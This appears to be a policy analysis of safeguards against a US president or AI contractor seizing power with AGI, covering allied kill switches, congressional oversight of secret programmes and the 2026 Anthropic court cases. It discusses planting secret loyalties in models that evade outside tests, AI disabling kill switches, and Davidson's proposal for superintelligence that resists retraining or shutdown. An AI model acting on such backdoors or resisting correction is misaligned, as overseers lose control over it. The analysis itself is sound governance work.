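A careful president would rely on the United States' power to make ordinary decisions alone rather than send troops. He could appoint loyal managers, give his own agencies the best access and gradually expand their use of AI. Each step would look like routine administration. Allied leaders would have to decide which step justified shutting down the most valuable machines in the world, and they would probably keep waiting for clearer evidence.

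### If the contractor corrupts the models

MacAskill's project would pay one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop its AI. Suppose the chief executive of a chosen company arranges for the model to be trained with a secret loyalty. The project's founders have voted for a specification that forbids this, and the finished model appears to comply.

Allied votes would help only if the allies could check the model. The founders could refuse to deploy it until their own experts had examined the training records, and nine governments would be harder to fool or bribe than one. They would also have a selfish reason to look hard, because a model loyal to an American executive would threaten all of them. But MacAskill's proposal does not give allied inspectors a right to work inside the contractor. Without that right, they might have to rely on testing the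 finished model from outside, and such tests mostly failed to reveal the loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted in small models.

If the loyalty escaped detection, the joint project would make the damage worse. The same compromised model would run in several countries, and because members had stopped training rival models, there might be no equally capable system to examine it with. The kill switches would help if someone discovered the plot in time and the compromised model was not also managing the data centres' security.

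Hiring several companies would reduce this danger, since each could check the others' work. The allies could insist on hiring several because the choice of contractor is a major decision.

### Why allies might want the job

MacAskill gives two reasons to expect a coalition of democracies to resist dictatorship better than one democracy would. First, each country fears that another will dominate it, so they will all insist on checks before they join. Second, few democratic leaders want to become dictators. One country might have a leader who does at the critical moment, but it is much less likely that most members of a coalition would.

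The second argument fits some of his voting rules better than others. If six founders must agree, a president with authoritarian ambitions needs the support of five other governments, most of which probably won't share his aims. But the president's 52% is enough to win any simple-majority vote, however good the other leaders' character.

Davidson gives allies a more self-interested reason to care about American democracy. Forethought published his plan for "middle powers" such as Britain, Japan and the European democracies. In it, he argues that these countries would want several American AI companies competing to sell to them, and that a democratic United States would be more likely to remain a strong ally. He also thinks many of their democracies look sturdier than America's.

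Davidson's plan has two stages. In the first, the middle powers use America's need for their help against China as leverage to secure access to the best AI. They build data centres for American companies, invest in them and support American foreign policy. They also prepare to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if Washington cuts off their access. Later, they demand kill switches on American data centres to guarantee the bargain. In the second stage, they insist that superintelligence be designed to refuse any order to crush them.

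Davidson acknowledges that the second stage would be difficult. To bind the United States fully, the AI would have to resist being retrained, switched off or replaced by a newer model. Americans would in effect permanently hand it military and political power, which he expects many would consider insane. The allies would also find it very hard to verify that nobody could overpower the AI, a task he compares to predicting who would win a civil war.

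Davidson's kill switches also have a different purpose from MacAskill's. Allies would use them if the United States withdrew access to AI. A president who abolished elections at home but kept selling AI to Britain and Japan on good terms would not give them that reason to retaliate.

### A promise that becomes more tempting to break

An American promise to share control of AGI would have to hold even after AGI made breaking it worthwhile. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the similar problem of how the United States could convince rivals such as China that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they would have less reason to attack first.

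One difficulty they identify is the power-shift problem, in which a penalty large enough to restrain a country today may look trivial once AI has made that country far stronger. In MacAskill's most extreme scenario, the economy doubles every year. A penalty worth 3% of national income would be severe today, but an economy growing that fast would make up the loss in about sixteen days. Other countries may also lose the means to impose any penalty.

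The type-shift problem is that leaders' intentions change. A new leader may not share the aims of the leader who made the promise, and the original leader may become more ambitious as domination starts to look possible. A treaty like MacAskill's would last through several presidencies, and the president who signed it might be the one least likely to abuse the project.

Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a country's reputation would be enough to enforce such a promise. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking faith with foreigners, especially if they gain from it. A large sacrifice at the outset is also weak evidence that a country will keep its word, because an aggressive government has even more reason than a peaceful one to gain time until it is strong. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about deposits that a country would forfeit if it broke its word, and about measures that would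 make the forbidden act impossible. Both are hard to arrange. Anyone with a model's weights, for instance, can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

The allied votes MacAskill proposes depend mostly on reputation and law, so these problems seriously weaken them. Putting half the machines abroad works more like a deposit, because a president who broke the agreement would lose access to them. That loss would hurt most in the early years. Later, American factories run by AI might replace the missing machines, and American AI might find a way to disable the kill switches. The allies would have the most leverage before AGI arrived, when they would also have the least evidence that anyone meant to abuse it.

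Allies do have some advantages over rivals. They would have machines on their own soil and a formal role in the project, whereas China would be watching from outside. Patell and Guest also point out that a promise may only need to last as long as the advantage it restrains. If other countries were likely to catch up within a few years, a safeguard that held for those years might be enough.

In another way, though, the allies' task is harder. A rival may decide not to start a war simply because it is unsure whether the United States could or would destroy it. An unreliable kill switch might likewise deter a cautious president, but stopping a seizure of power by one who was willing to gamble would take a mechanism that works.

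### Would allies act over a purely domestic seizure of power?

An allied prime minister who used a kill switch would be destroying or disabling property on American soil, which the president might treat as an act of war. The ally's economy might depend on the models it was shutting down, and its security on American troops. Belfield doubts that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could replace American protection against China, or that Britain and France could protect them instead. Britain gave up its say over the atomic bomb under much less pressure.

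The facts would also be disputed. A president who ignored a court or postponed an election would have lawyers to defend him and millions of supporters. Foreign leaders would be taking sides in American politics with incomplete information. If they were wrong, they would have wrecked the project and given the president an excuse for emergency powers.

The best reason for an ally to act is that an American dictator with AGI might go on to dominate other countries too. An ally that waited until he turned against it would act too late. But this danger would be uncertain and some way off, while the harm from a shutdown would be immediate. Most allied governments would probably protest, negotiate and hope that Americans solved the problem themselves.

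The chance that the kill switch is used depends heavily on how many allies must agree. If each of the eight has a one-in-five chance of being willing to act, and they decide independently, there is an 83% chance that somebody uses a switch available to any one of them, but only about a one-in-800 chance if six must agree. Real governments would consult each other, so the true figures would be less extreme. A switch that any one ally could use would also produce far more false alarms.

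Allies would be more likely to act if the treaty set a trigger in advance. It could let them suspend the project's American sites if a president defied a final Supreme Court ruling, or if the leaders of both parties in Congress asked them to. Allied leaders would then be answering a request from an American institution instead of judging American politics themselves. A pause that ended automatically after a few weeks would also be easier to order than the destruction of a data centre. MacAskill's plan includes none of these provisions. A president who expected such a request could also try to stop Congress from meeting.

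### What allies have now

Allied governments currently have no dependable right even to use the best American models. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the models and said it believed officials had acted because users could get round Fable 5's safeguards. Two days later, Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relayed a report that the administration would refuse the models to America's partners in the G7 group of rich democracies. Washington eased the ban later that month for some "trusted" American firms, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*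 (2026).

Britain has come closest to real oversight. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests leading models before release, but only with the companies' permission. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official giving the reason as "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to the institute.

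The administration dropped the request about two and a half weeks after it became public, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Telegraph report in The Straits Times. British testers can again examine models early if the companies agree. The episode suggests that a president might be able to keep allies from inspecting a model just by asking. The institute also focuses on what models can do and how people might misuse them, so its tests might not reveal that a model is loyal to the president.

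Belfield's proposal for a US-led partnership is closer to present politics than MacAskill's. It resembles the programme that developed the F-35 fighter, in which allies share the cost and receive different levels of access. The main computers would be in the United States. Allies would probably receive information and give advice, while the US government made the decisions. Allies could object or leave, but they would have no votes or kill switches.

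Belfield ranks this partnership as more resistant to misuse, but less feasible, than either a purely American government project or private development. Belfield argues that American officials would have to explain their plans to foreign partners, which would make it harder for one leader to make a reckless decision in secret. The project would also lose money and chips if the allies left. But once it had trained a powerful enough model, a president might no longer care whether they did.

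MacAskill thinks the United States might agree to give allies votes and kill switches to attract foreign researchers, secure its supply of chips and share costs, which could reach a trillion dollars for a single training run. The allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment if it refused. He accepts that many of these threats are far outside current politics, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe that superintelligence is close. That belief could just as easily make the United States more determined to keep control.

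### Verdict

MacAskill's project would best constrain a president early on, when four allies could together block approval of AI that was loyal to him. This veto depends on writing the six-of-nine rule into the treaty. Once a president had seized the American sites, kill switches might delay him, but only if they worked under military occupation, he had no usable copy of the weights elsewhere, and allied leaders were willing to risk a confrontation over American domestic politics. Kill switches would offer little protection against a gradual self-coup.

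The project would protect better against a company than the Quebec model did, because allied governments could refuse to deploy an AI model until they had examined it. They would need inspectors inside the contractor to use that power well. If the president and the contractor worked together, the president could use his majority on ordinary decisions to protect the contractor from scrutiny, and the allies would have to find the hidden loyalty before they approved the AI model.

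## Congress and secret military programmes

Congress has a legal right, which no ally has, to learn about the American government's most secret military work, and it can refuse to fund that work. Both powers would matter if the government built or ran advanced AI in secret. It might do so through a special access programme, a military programme with tighter security than its level of classification normally requires. Patell and Guest think the Pentagon might use such programmes to protect new weapons derived from powerful AI.

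### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Section 119 of title 10 of the U.S. Code sets out what the Pentagon owes the "defense committees", which are the Armed Services and Appropriations Committees of each chamber, together with the appropriators' defence subcommittees. Combined with the Pentagon's own rules, it would take a new AI programme through these steps:

1. The secretary of defense or the deputy secretary approves the programme.
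2. The department notifies the defence committees and waits 30 days before starting.
3. By 1 February each year, the secretary reports on every new programme, giving the reason for the extra secrecy, the estimated cost and any existing programmes that resemble it.
4. By 1 March, the secretary reports on every programme in the budget, with a brief description, the main milestones, the cost so far and the expected cost over the next few years.
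5. The secretary normally gives 14 days' notice before changing a programme's classification or making secret information about it public.

According to a note in the Code, the duty to send the two yearly reports ended on 31 December 2021. The note does not mention the 30-day wait, and the Pentagon's 2024 rules still provide for reports to Congress.

The reports required under section 119 are mostly about money, and could help a committee catch waste or two programmes doing the same job. But the section does not require the department to explain whom an AI system obeys, how engineers trained it or how it would respond to an illegal order. A description as brief as "control software for autonomous aircraft" might meet the requirement.

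### How few people learn of a waived programme

The secretary can leave information out of these reports, case by case, after deciding that including it would harm national security. The secretary must still give the information, and the reason for withholding it, to the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee. The Pentagon calls such a programme "waived" and keeps even its existence secret.

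According to the Federation of American Scientists, eight of the 535 voting members of Congress may learn of a waived programme. The statute's wording allows up to twelve if the leaders of the two appropriations subcommittees count separately. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) also gives access to the committees' staff directors and one security manager per committee. Intelligence committee leaders have access if the programme falls within their remit. Anyone else needs permission from the secretary or deputy secretary of defense, so the department decides whether its overseers may consult a colleague or an AI expert.

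Members could also miss part of a programme they know about. The Pentagon groups its programmes under "umbrellas", each divided into compartments and sub-compartments. A member with access to an umbrella can see everything beneath it except the waived parts. A committee could therefore know that the Pentagon was building an AI command system without knowing about a waived sub-compartment in which engineers trained the system to put the president's orders above the law.

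The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) bars contractors and their employees from giving Congress material on secret military programmes without approval from the Pentagon office that manages those programmes. Bills to protect whistleblowers in AI companies would help engineers who work on these programmes only if the bills also covered secret government work.

Still, a few well-placed members can have a large effect, as the two senators who objected to Britain's atomic veto showed in 1947. The Constitution also protects members from prosecution for what they say in congressional debate. Senator Mike Gravel relied on that protection in 1971 when he read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. A member could alert the whole country to a secret AI programme in the same way, but would need to be sure enough of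 the danger to reveal a military secret.

A president could not lawfully avoid Congress by moving the project out of the Pentagon. A 2022 law, the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*, applies to secret programmes in parts of the government that older rules don't cover, including any set up at the president's direction. The law contains no waiver. Before spending any money, the agency must notify the two party leaders in each chamber, wait 30 days and brief them, but it does not have to tell anyone else.

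Patell and Guest suggest barring waived status for programmes derived from AI, either in Pentagon policy or by statute. They want to reassure foreign governments, but the change would also let many more members of Congress see what a president was building. Congress could also require each report to state who can give an AI system orders, who can change its training and how it handles conflicting orders.

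### Covert action

In a covert action, the government tries to influence conditions abroad while hiding its role. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must approve each action in a written "finding" and normally report it to the intelligence committees before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit the report to eight people: the party leaders in both chambers and the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees. The president must then tell the other committee members that a restricted finding exists and give them a general description of it.

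A president who gives no advance notice must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The law sets no number of days, and Patell and Guest note that the White House and Congress have disagreed about what the phrase means. If a decision is too urgent for a written finding, the president must have it recorded in writing at the time and turn that record into a finding within 48 hours. Patell and Guest also describe a 48-hour limit on notifying Congress, but the 48-hour deadline in the statute is for producing the written finding.

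After 180 days, the president must either open a restricted finding to the full committees or give the eight leaders new reasons for keeping it restricted. The president can renew the restriction this way indefinitely. Even the few who are told may not learn much. The Congressional Research Service (2019) cites observers who described limited notices in an earlier period as oral and often cursory.

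The law forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media. A president who secretly used AI to manipulate voters would break this rule. But the duty to notify Congress applies to operations abroad, so Congress would have to find out some other way.

### War powers and a strike without soldiers

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president who sends forces into hostilities to report to Congress within 48 hours, and to end their involvement within 60 days unless Congress approves. Presidents of both parties have found ways around it. Patell and Guest recall that officials argued in 2011 that air strikes in Libya did not amount to "hostilities", and in 2018 that strikes in Syria were not war in the constitutional sense. The Libya argument rested partly on the low risk to American troops, so a president using uncrewed weapons could make it more easily.

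A new law could have a similar gap. The War Powers Consultation Act of 2014, which Congress never passed, defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation "involving members of the armed forces" that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. Patell and Guest point out that an AI-run first strike could fall outside this definition because no human member of the armed forces might take part, or because the president might expect it to be over within days. Congress could close the gap by covering any use of force, however short, by people or systems under American control.

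Sixty days is also a long time if AI is doing the planning. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect that a system could do at least a month's thinking in a day. At that rate, it could do five years' worth before the deadline.

The resolution would do little to stop a president from using AI-controlled forces against Americans at home. Other laws restrict the use of the military in domestic policing, but the Insurrection Act lets the president send in troops largely on the president's own judgement.

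### Congress's tools, and who has to carry them out

Congress can refuse money, demand evidence, reject nominees and remove a president. Most of these powers work only if somebody in the executive cooperates.

Congress's broadest check is its control of spending. Under the Constitution, the government can spend only what Congress has appropriated, but Treasury and agency officials make the payments. In August 2025 President Donald Trump told Congress that he would not spend about $4.9 billion of foreign aid it had approved. He did so late enough in the financial year for the money to expire before Congress had to respond. The Supreme Court let him keep withholding about $4 billion while a lawsuit continued.

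It is hard for a president to spend money that Congress has refused, because many officials and suppliers would have to break the law. AI could make this easier by reducing the amount needed. A president who has replaced much of the civil service with AI has fewer salaries to pay, and if the government already owns the data centres, it can run them for some time while paying for little more than electricity.

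Committees can issue subpoenas for documents and testimony. If an official refuses, a chamber can ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but the department answers to the president. The chamber can also sue. In 2019 the House subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House lawyer, and got his testimony only after two years of litigation and bargaining. Subpoenas work better against a company, because a president who feared the company would want the Justice Department to enforce them.

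Congress also relies on inspectors general, officials inside federal agencies who investigate wrongdoing and report it to Congress. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful, but did not reinstate the inspectors.

Congress also cannot count on an independent AI regulator whose leaders the president cannot dismiss. Caputo (2026) explains in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended the 90-year-old arrangement under which Congress could protect the heads of expert agencies from removal. A president could probably replace the head of a new AI safety commission just when it became inconvenient.

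The Senate can refuse on its own to confirm a defence secretary, but the president can often fill the post with an acting official for months. Once the Senate has confirmed someone, it has little power over them.

Impeachment depends least on the executive. The House can impeach a president by a simple majority, and the Senate can remove one by a two-thirds vote, though it has never done so. Soldiers and officials would then have to stop obeying the removed president, but an AI system trained to obey that person might continue to do so. Congress also has to be able to meet, as South Korea's legislature managed to do when it voted down martial law in 2024.

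### The votes on the Iran war

The 2026 war with Iran shows how Congress's control over military force works when a president resists it. JURIST's *US Senate rejects war powers resolution on Iran* (2026) reports that in March the Senate voted 53 to 47 against requiring Trump to seek approval for continuing the war. The House also refused to require it.

Support for the war weakened as it continued. In early June the House passed a resolution to end it, and on 23 June, about four months into the war, the Senate agreed by 50 votes to 48, with four Republicans joining the Democrats, according to Michigan Public's *In symbolic vote, Congress directs Trump to remove forces from Iran war* (2026).

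Legal experts consider it unsettled whether the resolution had any legal force, according to Prothom Alo's *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump*. Congress had passed a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. The 1973 law provides for such resolutions so that Congress can end military operations without the president's consent. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such measures must go to the president to have legal effect. Administration officials, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, argue that war powers resolutions are unconstitutional, News From The States reports.

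Congress could instead pass a measure that goes to the president, but he can veto it. PolitiFact notes that Trump vetoed two such measures in his first term, one on Yemen and one on Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that no war powers resolution has ever survived a veto. Overriding a veto in June would have taken 66 of the 98 senators who voted, sixteen more than supported the resolution.

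The day after the Senate vote, Trump told Republican senators at a lunch that those who had defied him were "losers". One of them, Bill Cassidy, said he would not change his vote until he got a briefing. According to *Some House Republicans defect to again pass resolution* (Jalonick, 2026), the White House gave him a private meeting, and he switched sides when the Senate voted again late at night. A president who controls secret information can decide which doubtful senators see it and when, though Cassidy may simply have found the briefing convincing.

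On 23 July, while American air strikes continued, the House voted again to halt the Iran war, by 214 to 208. Zengerle (2026), in *US House votes to curb Trump's Iran war powers but Senate backs president*, reported that the Senate blocked a similar measure hours later. Another attempt failed in the Senate in September, by 49 votes to 50. According to *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution* (2026), one more vote in favour would have produced a tie, which the vice president could have broken for Trump.

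Senator Tim Kaine, who led the Democrats' campaign, turned in July to trying to block funding for the war, and Representative Gregory Meeks suggested suing the administration, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. By then the war had cost $37.5 billion, and House Republicans had adopted a $95 billion package for it and other Trump priorities.

Many Republicans supported the war on its merits and might vote very differently if a president tried to seize power. A sudden, obvious coup could unite Congress quickly, but in a gradual self-coup the president would offer a legal justification for each step and his party would mostly defend him. Congress might again need months to assemble a majority, and the president could ignore its vote.

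### Giving Congress AI of its own

Supporters of domestic institutions can accept all this and still argue for strengthening Congress rather than bringing in foreign governments. Congress already has the constitutional authority to write rules for the executive's AI and control its budget. American voters elect its members, so it avoids the sovereignty objection that helped end Britain's veto. It also has a stake in how a president governs at home, where allies have the weakest claim to interfere.

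Fisher (2025) makes this argument in detail in *Liberty by Design*, a short book on governing a society that runs on AI. The executive does most of the government's work, so Fisher expects AI to multiply its power far more than that of Congress. In Fisher's view, human legislators could not keep up with the executive by passing better laws alone. Fisher therefore wants the law to guarantee every member of Congress AI as strong as the executive's best, and to give Congress as a whole as much computing power as the executive has.

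Congress would use this AI to monitor the executive's AI continuously. Its automated inspectors would have access to every input and output and all the recorded reasoning, and could examine far more work than human inspectors general can. Both branches would vet the inspectors for impartiality. If the inspectors found unconstitutional conduct, Congress could quickly suspend payments for the executive's computing. Fisher thinks speed is essential because a month's delay might allow as much damage as years of subversion by human officials.

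Fisher designs the system on the assumption that Americans will one day elect a would-be tyrant. He also wants government AI to refuse unconstitutional orders, and wants auditors to check how companies train it. Auditing would start while people still build the models, so the first trusted systems could help check later ones.

Caputo offers a more modest plan for ordinary agencies, which have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI. Each AI system that an agency uses for official decisions would have a file recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. An agency that changed a model enough to alter how a rule is applied would have to go through the legal process for changing the rule. Judges would defer to agencies that had properly audited their AI. Congress and the courts could use AI to search long technical records and test the assumptions behind a decision. Caputo thinks today's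 technology could support the basic system, given testing and legal safeguards. But the plan relies on court review and records that outsiders can examine, so it would be much harder to apply to secret military programmes.

Fisher's inspectors would make it much harder for a president to hide a gradual self-coup inside government computer systems, but only if they saw everything. A president could run a second system on computers the inspectors did not know about, or claim that national security required keeping inspectors out of waived programmes. The company that supplied Congress's AI might also have given it a secret loyalty. Using several independently built systems would reduce that danger but not remove it.

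Suspending payments would work best if a private cloud company owned the computers and was willing to turn them off. It would do little against a government-owned data centre guarded by soldiers. Congress would also have to pass these reforms before it needed them, either with the president's signature or with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A president who wanted to keep an advantage over Congress would have good reason to veto them.

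### The 2026 bills and the new Congress

A law that restrains AI companies can also make a president more powerful. A "kill switch" bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. That could stop an AI company's chief executive whose models were about to help him seize power. But the department answers to the president, who could use the same authority to shut down a company that refused to help him while leaving a cooperative rival running. The danger would depend on whether a judge must approve an order, how soon the order lapses and whether Congress is told immediately.

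The defence bill is the most obvious place to change the rules on secret programmes, because Congress passes one every year. Patell and Guest describe a provision in the bill for 2026 that requires the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of AI, whose work would include proposing guardrails against misuse. The committee might propose good rules, but it would be part of the department those rules were meant to restrain. Congress was still working on the next defence bill in early December 2026. Any bill it has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to start again.

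The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections matters most for investigations. In any chamber where they hold the majority, they will choose the committee chairs, who control hearings and have the most influence over subpoenas. The senior member from each party already has access to waived programmes, so the change will not let more people in, but it will give some of these members more power to act on what they know. Democrats will still need many Republican votes to override a veto or remove a president.

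### Verdict

Congress could best check a president before he tried to concentrate power, by banning waived AI programmes, putting its own inspectors inside the project and attaching conditions to its funding. If he tried anyway, a few informed members might raise the alarm, but Congress would depend on officials, soldiers and suppliers to enforce its decisions. Its record in 2025 and 2026 suggests that a president with a loyal party could ignore it for months.

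Congress is stronger against a company acting alone, because the executive would usually want to enforce Congress's subpoenas and laws. But the reporting rules cover government programmes, so they would not require a company to tell Congress that it was training a secretly loyal model. If the president and the company worked together inside a waived programme, the secrecy rules would protect them both.

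## The courts: Anthropic against the Department of War, 2026

Judges can overrule a president without waiting for a majority in Congress, but only if somebody brings a case. Anthropic brought two in March 2026. The Department of War, the executive's name for the Department of Defense since 2025, had excluded the company from military work after it refused to let the department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. A president trying to seize power would want AI for both. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the executive had acted unlawfully. A month later, an appeals court in Washington applied a different law and upheld the exclusion.

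### The contract dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department prohibited both uses from the start. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department did not treat these terms as a security risk before the dispute. It had cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after vetting it for 18 months.

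In autumn 2025 the Department of War discussed putting Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A promise to obey the law would not have met that objection, because much of what Anthropic feared might be legal.

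The restrictions were weaker than they seem from the argument over them, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what officials asked Claude to do. If the department had broken its promise, the company might have learned of it only from a leak.

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would let the government exclude its products on security grounds. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, treating it as essential to national security.

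Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received them, Under Secretary Emil Michael told Amodei by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* records that, as of September, no other American company had ever received such a designation.

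### Why there were two cases

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. Congress passed the first in 2010 to protect sensitive military systems from sabotage by hostile powers. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains that a supplier can challenge an exclusion under the 2018 law only in that court, so Anthropic filed both there and in San Francisco on 9 March.

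| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add a malicious function or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add a malicious function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Interim ruling | Designation blocked, 26 March | Designation left in force, 8 April |
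| Final ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September |

Anthropic had to win both cases to clear its name, but the department could keep Claude out of its systems by winning either one.

### The San Francisco injunction

Judge Rita Lin blocked the executive's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. In *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), she noted that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed the department could stop buying Claude. She was concerned that it had gone much further. Under Hegseth's announcement, a company that used Claude to answer customers' questions could not be a defence contractor.

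Lin found that the government was probably punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press, which would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government had also given the company no chance to respond and had not considered milder measures, although the 2010 law requires it to. In the accompanying order, Lin (2026) restored the situation as it stood on 27 February. She did not require the department to use Claude, and she delayed the order by seven days so that the government could appeal.

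By then the government's lawyers had abandoned part of Hegseth's announcement, which he had made on social media. They told Lin that military contractors could still use Claude for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026). But the post had been doing damage for weeks, since some agencies had already said they would end their contracts.

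### Washington declines to intervene

Anthropic also asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case continued. Three judges refused on 8 April. They accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm and promised a fast hearing, but did not decide who was right about the law. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military procurement during the war with Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

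During any war, this way of weighing harms favours the executive, however strong the case against it. Davidson's account of how a president might take power also begins with a foreign threat that justifies buying AI weapons quickly. The judges also counted only the harm to Anthropic, not what might happen to the public if every AI supplier learned that refusing the department was ruinous.

At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, sharply criticised his decision, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

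### Lin's judgment of 27 August

When the government had to produce its evidence in San Francisco, it had little. Its whole rationale was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth made their announcements. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude, or change how it behaved, during a military operation.

The evidence did not support this. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the department or a contractor, the company cannot access it, change it or shut it down. Updating Claude means replacing it with a newly trained model, which the department and its cloud suppliers test first. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

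The remaining argument was that the department could not trust Anthropic. Michael's memorandum said that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin thought the government's conduct showed that it did not really fear sabotage. It had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, and in April it was discussing how to use the company's new Mythos model for cybersecurity.

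She ruled that the executive had violated the First Amendment, the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process and the 2010 law. She cancelled the designation made under that law and permanently blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute had filed the only outside brief supporting the department in Washington. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he argued that Lin's judgment gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. His concern is reasonable, because an army cannot easily plan around a tool whose maker may object to the next operation. But the department could have solved that problem by buying from another supplier.

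### The D.C. Circuit decides for the department

Katsas and Rao ruled for the department on 25 September, with Henderson dissenting. Most of the case depended on the word "manipulate", which Katsas read to mean controlling how a product works, with or without a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so on this reading it manipulates Claude in a way that could deny the department a function it wants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Katsas answered the point about remote access by noting that Anthropic shapes each new version and that the department could not keep using old ones for ever.

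Katsas and Lin also drew different conclusions from the same incidents. Katsas wrote that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had examined one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that officials were using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Katsas gave weight to a dispute over Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Lin noted that Amodei had told the department he did not object to that use.

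On free speech, Katsas relied on the order of events. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces his reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the department kept giving it work throughout 2024 and 2025. The department acted only when Anthropic rejected the contract term, so Katsas concluded that the refusal prompted the designation.

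The contract dispute explains well why the department acted when it did, but not why Trump barred Anthropic from agencies that had nothing to do with the military, or why Michael listed the company's press statements as a reason. The executive may have wanted both to secure an unrestricted supplier and to make an example of one that had argued in public. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing Anthropic's exclusion from the department's own supply chain, the action that the contract dispute explains best.

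Katsas also accepted how the department had handled Anthropic's right to respond. The 2018 law normally requires notice before an exclusion but allows a delay in an emergency. The department sent its supporting material on 19 March, and Hegseth rejected Anthropic's reply on 3 June. Katsas held that any earlier mistake had done no harm, since Anthropic had now responded without success. The ruling gives the executive little reason to hear a company before excluding it, because it can hear objections afterwards and let the same official review his own decision.

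### Henderson's dissent

Henderson argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words beside it in the 2018 law, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", so the law covers deliberate subversion carried out by deception. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade association that had filed in support of Anthropic, quotes her warning that the majority's reading applies to any contractor willing and able to enforce limits the department considers too strict. She also pointed out that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same designation. She did not reach the free-speech question.

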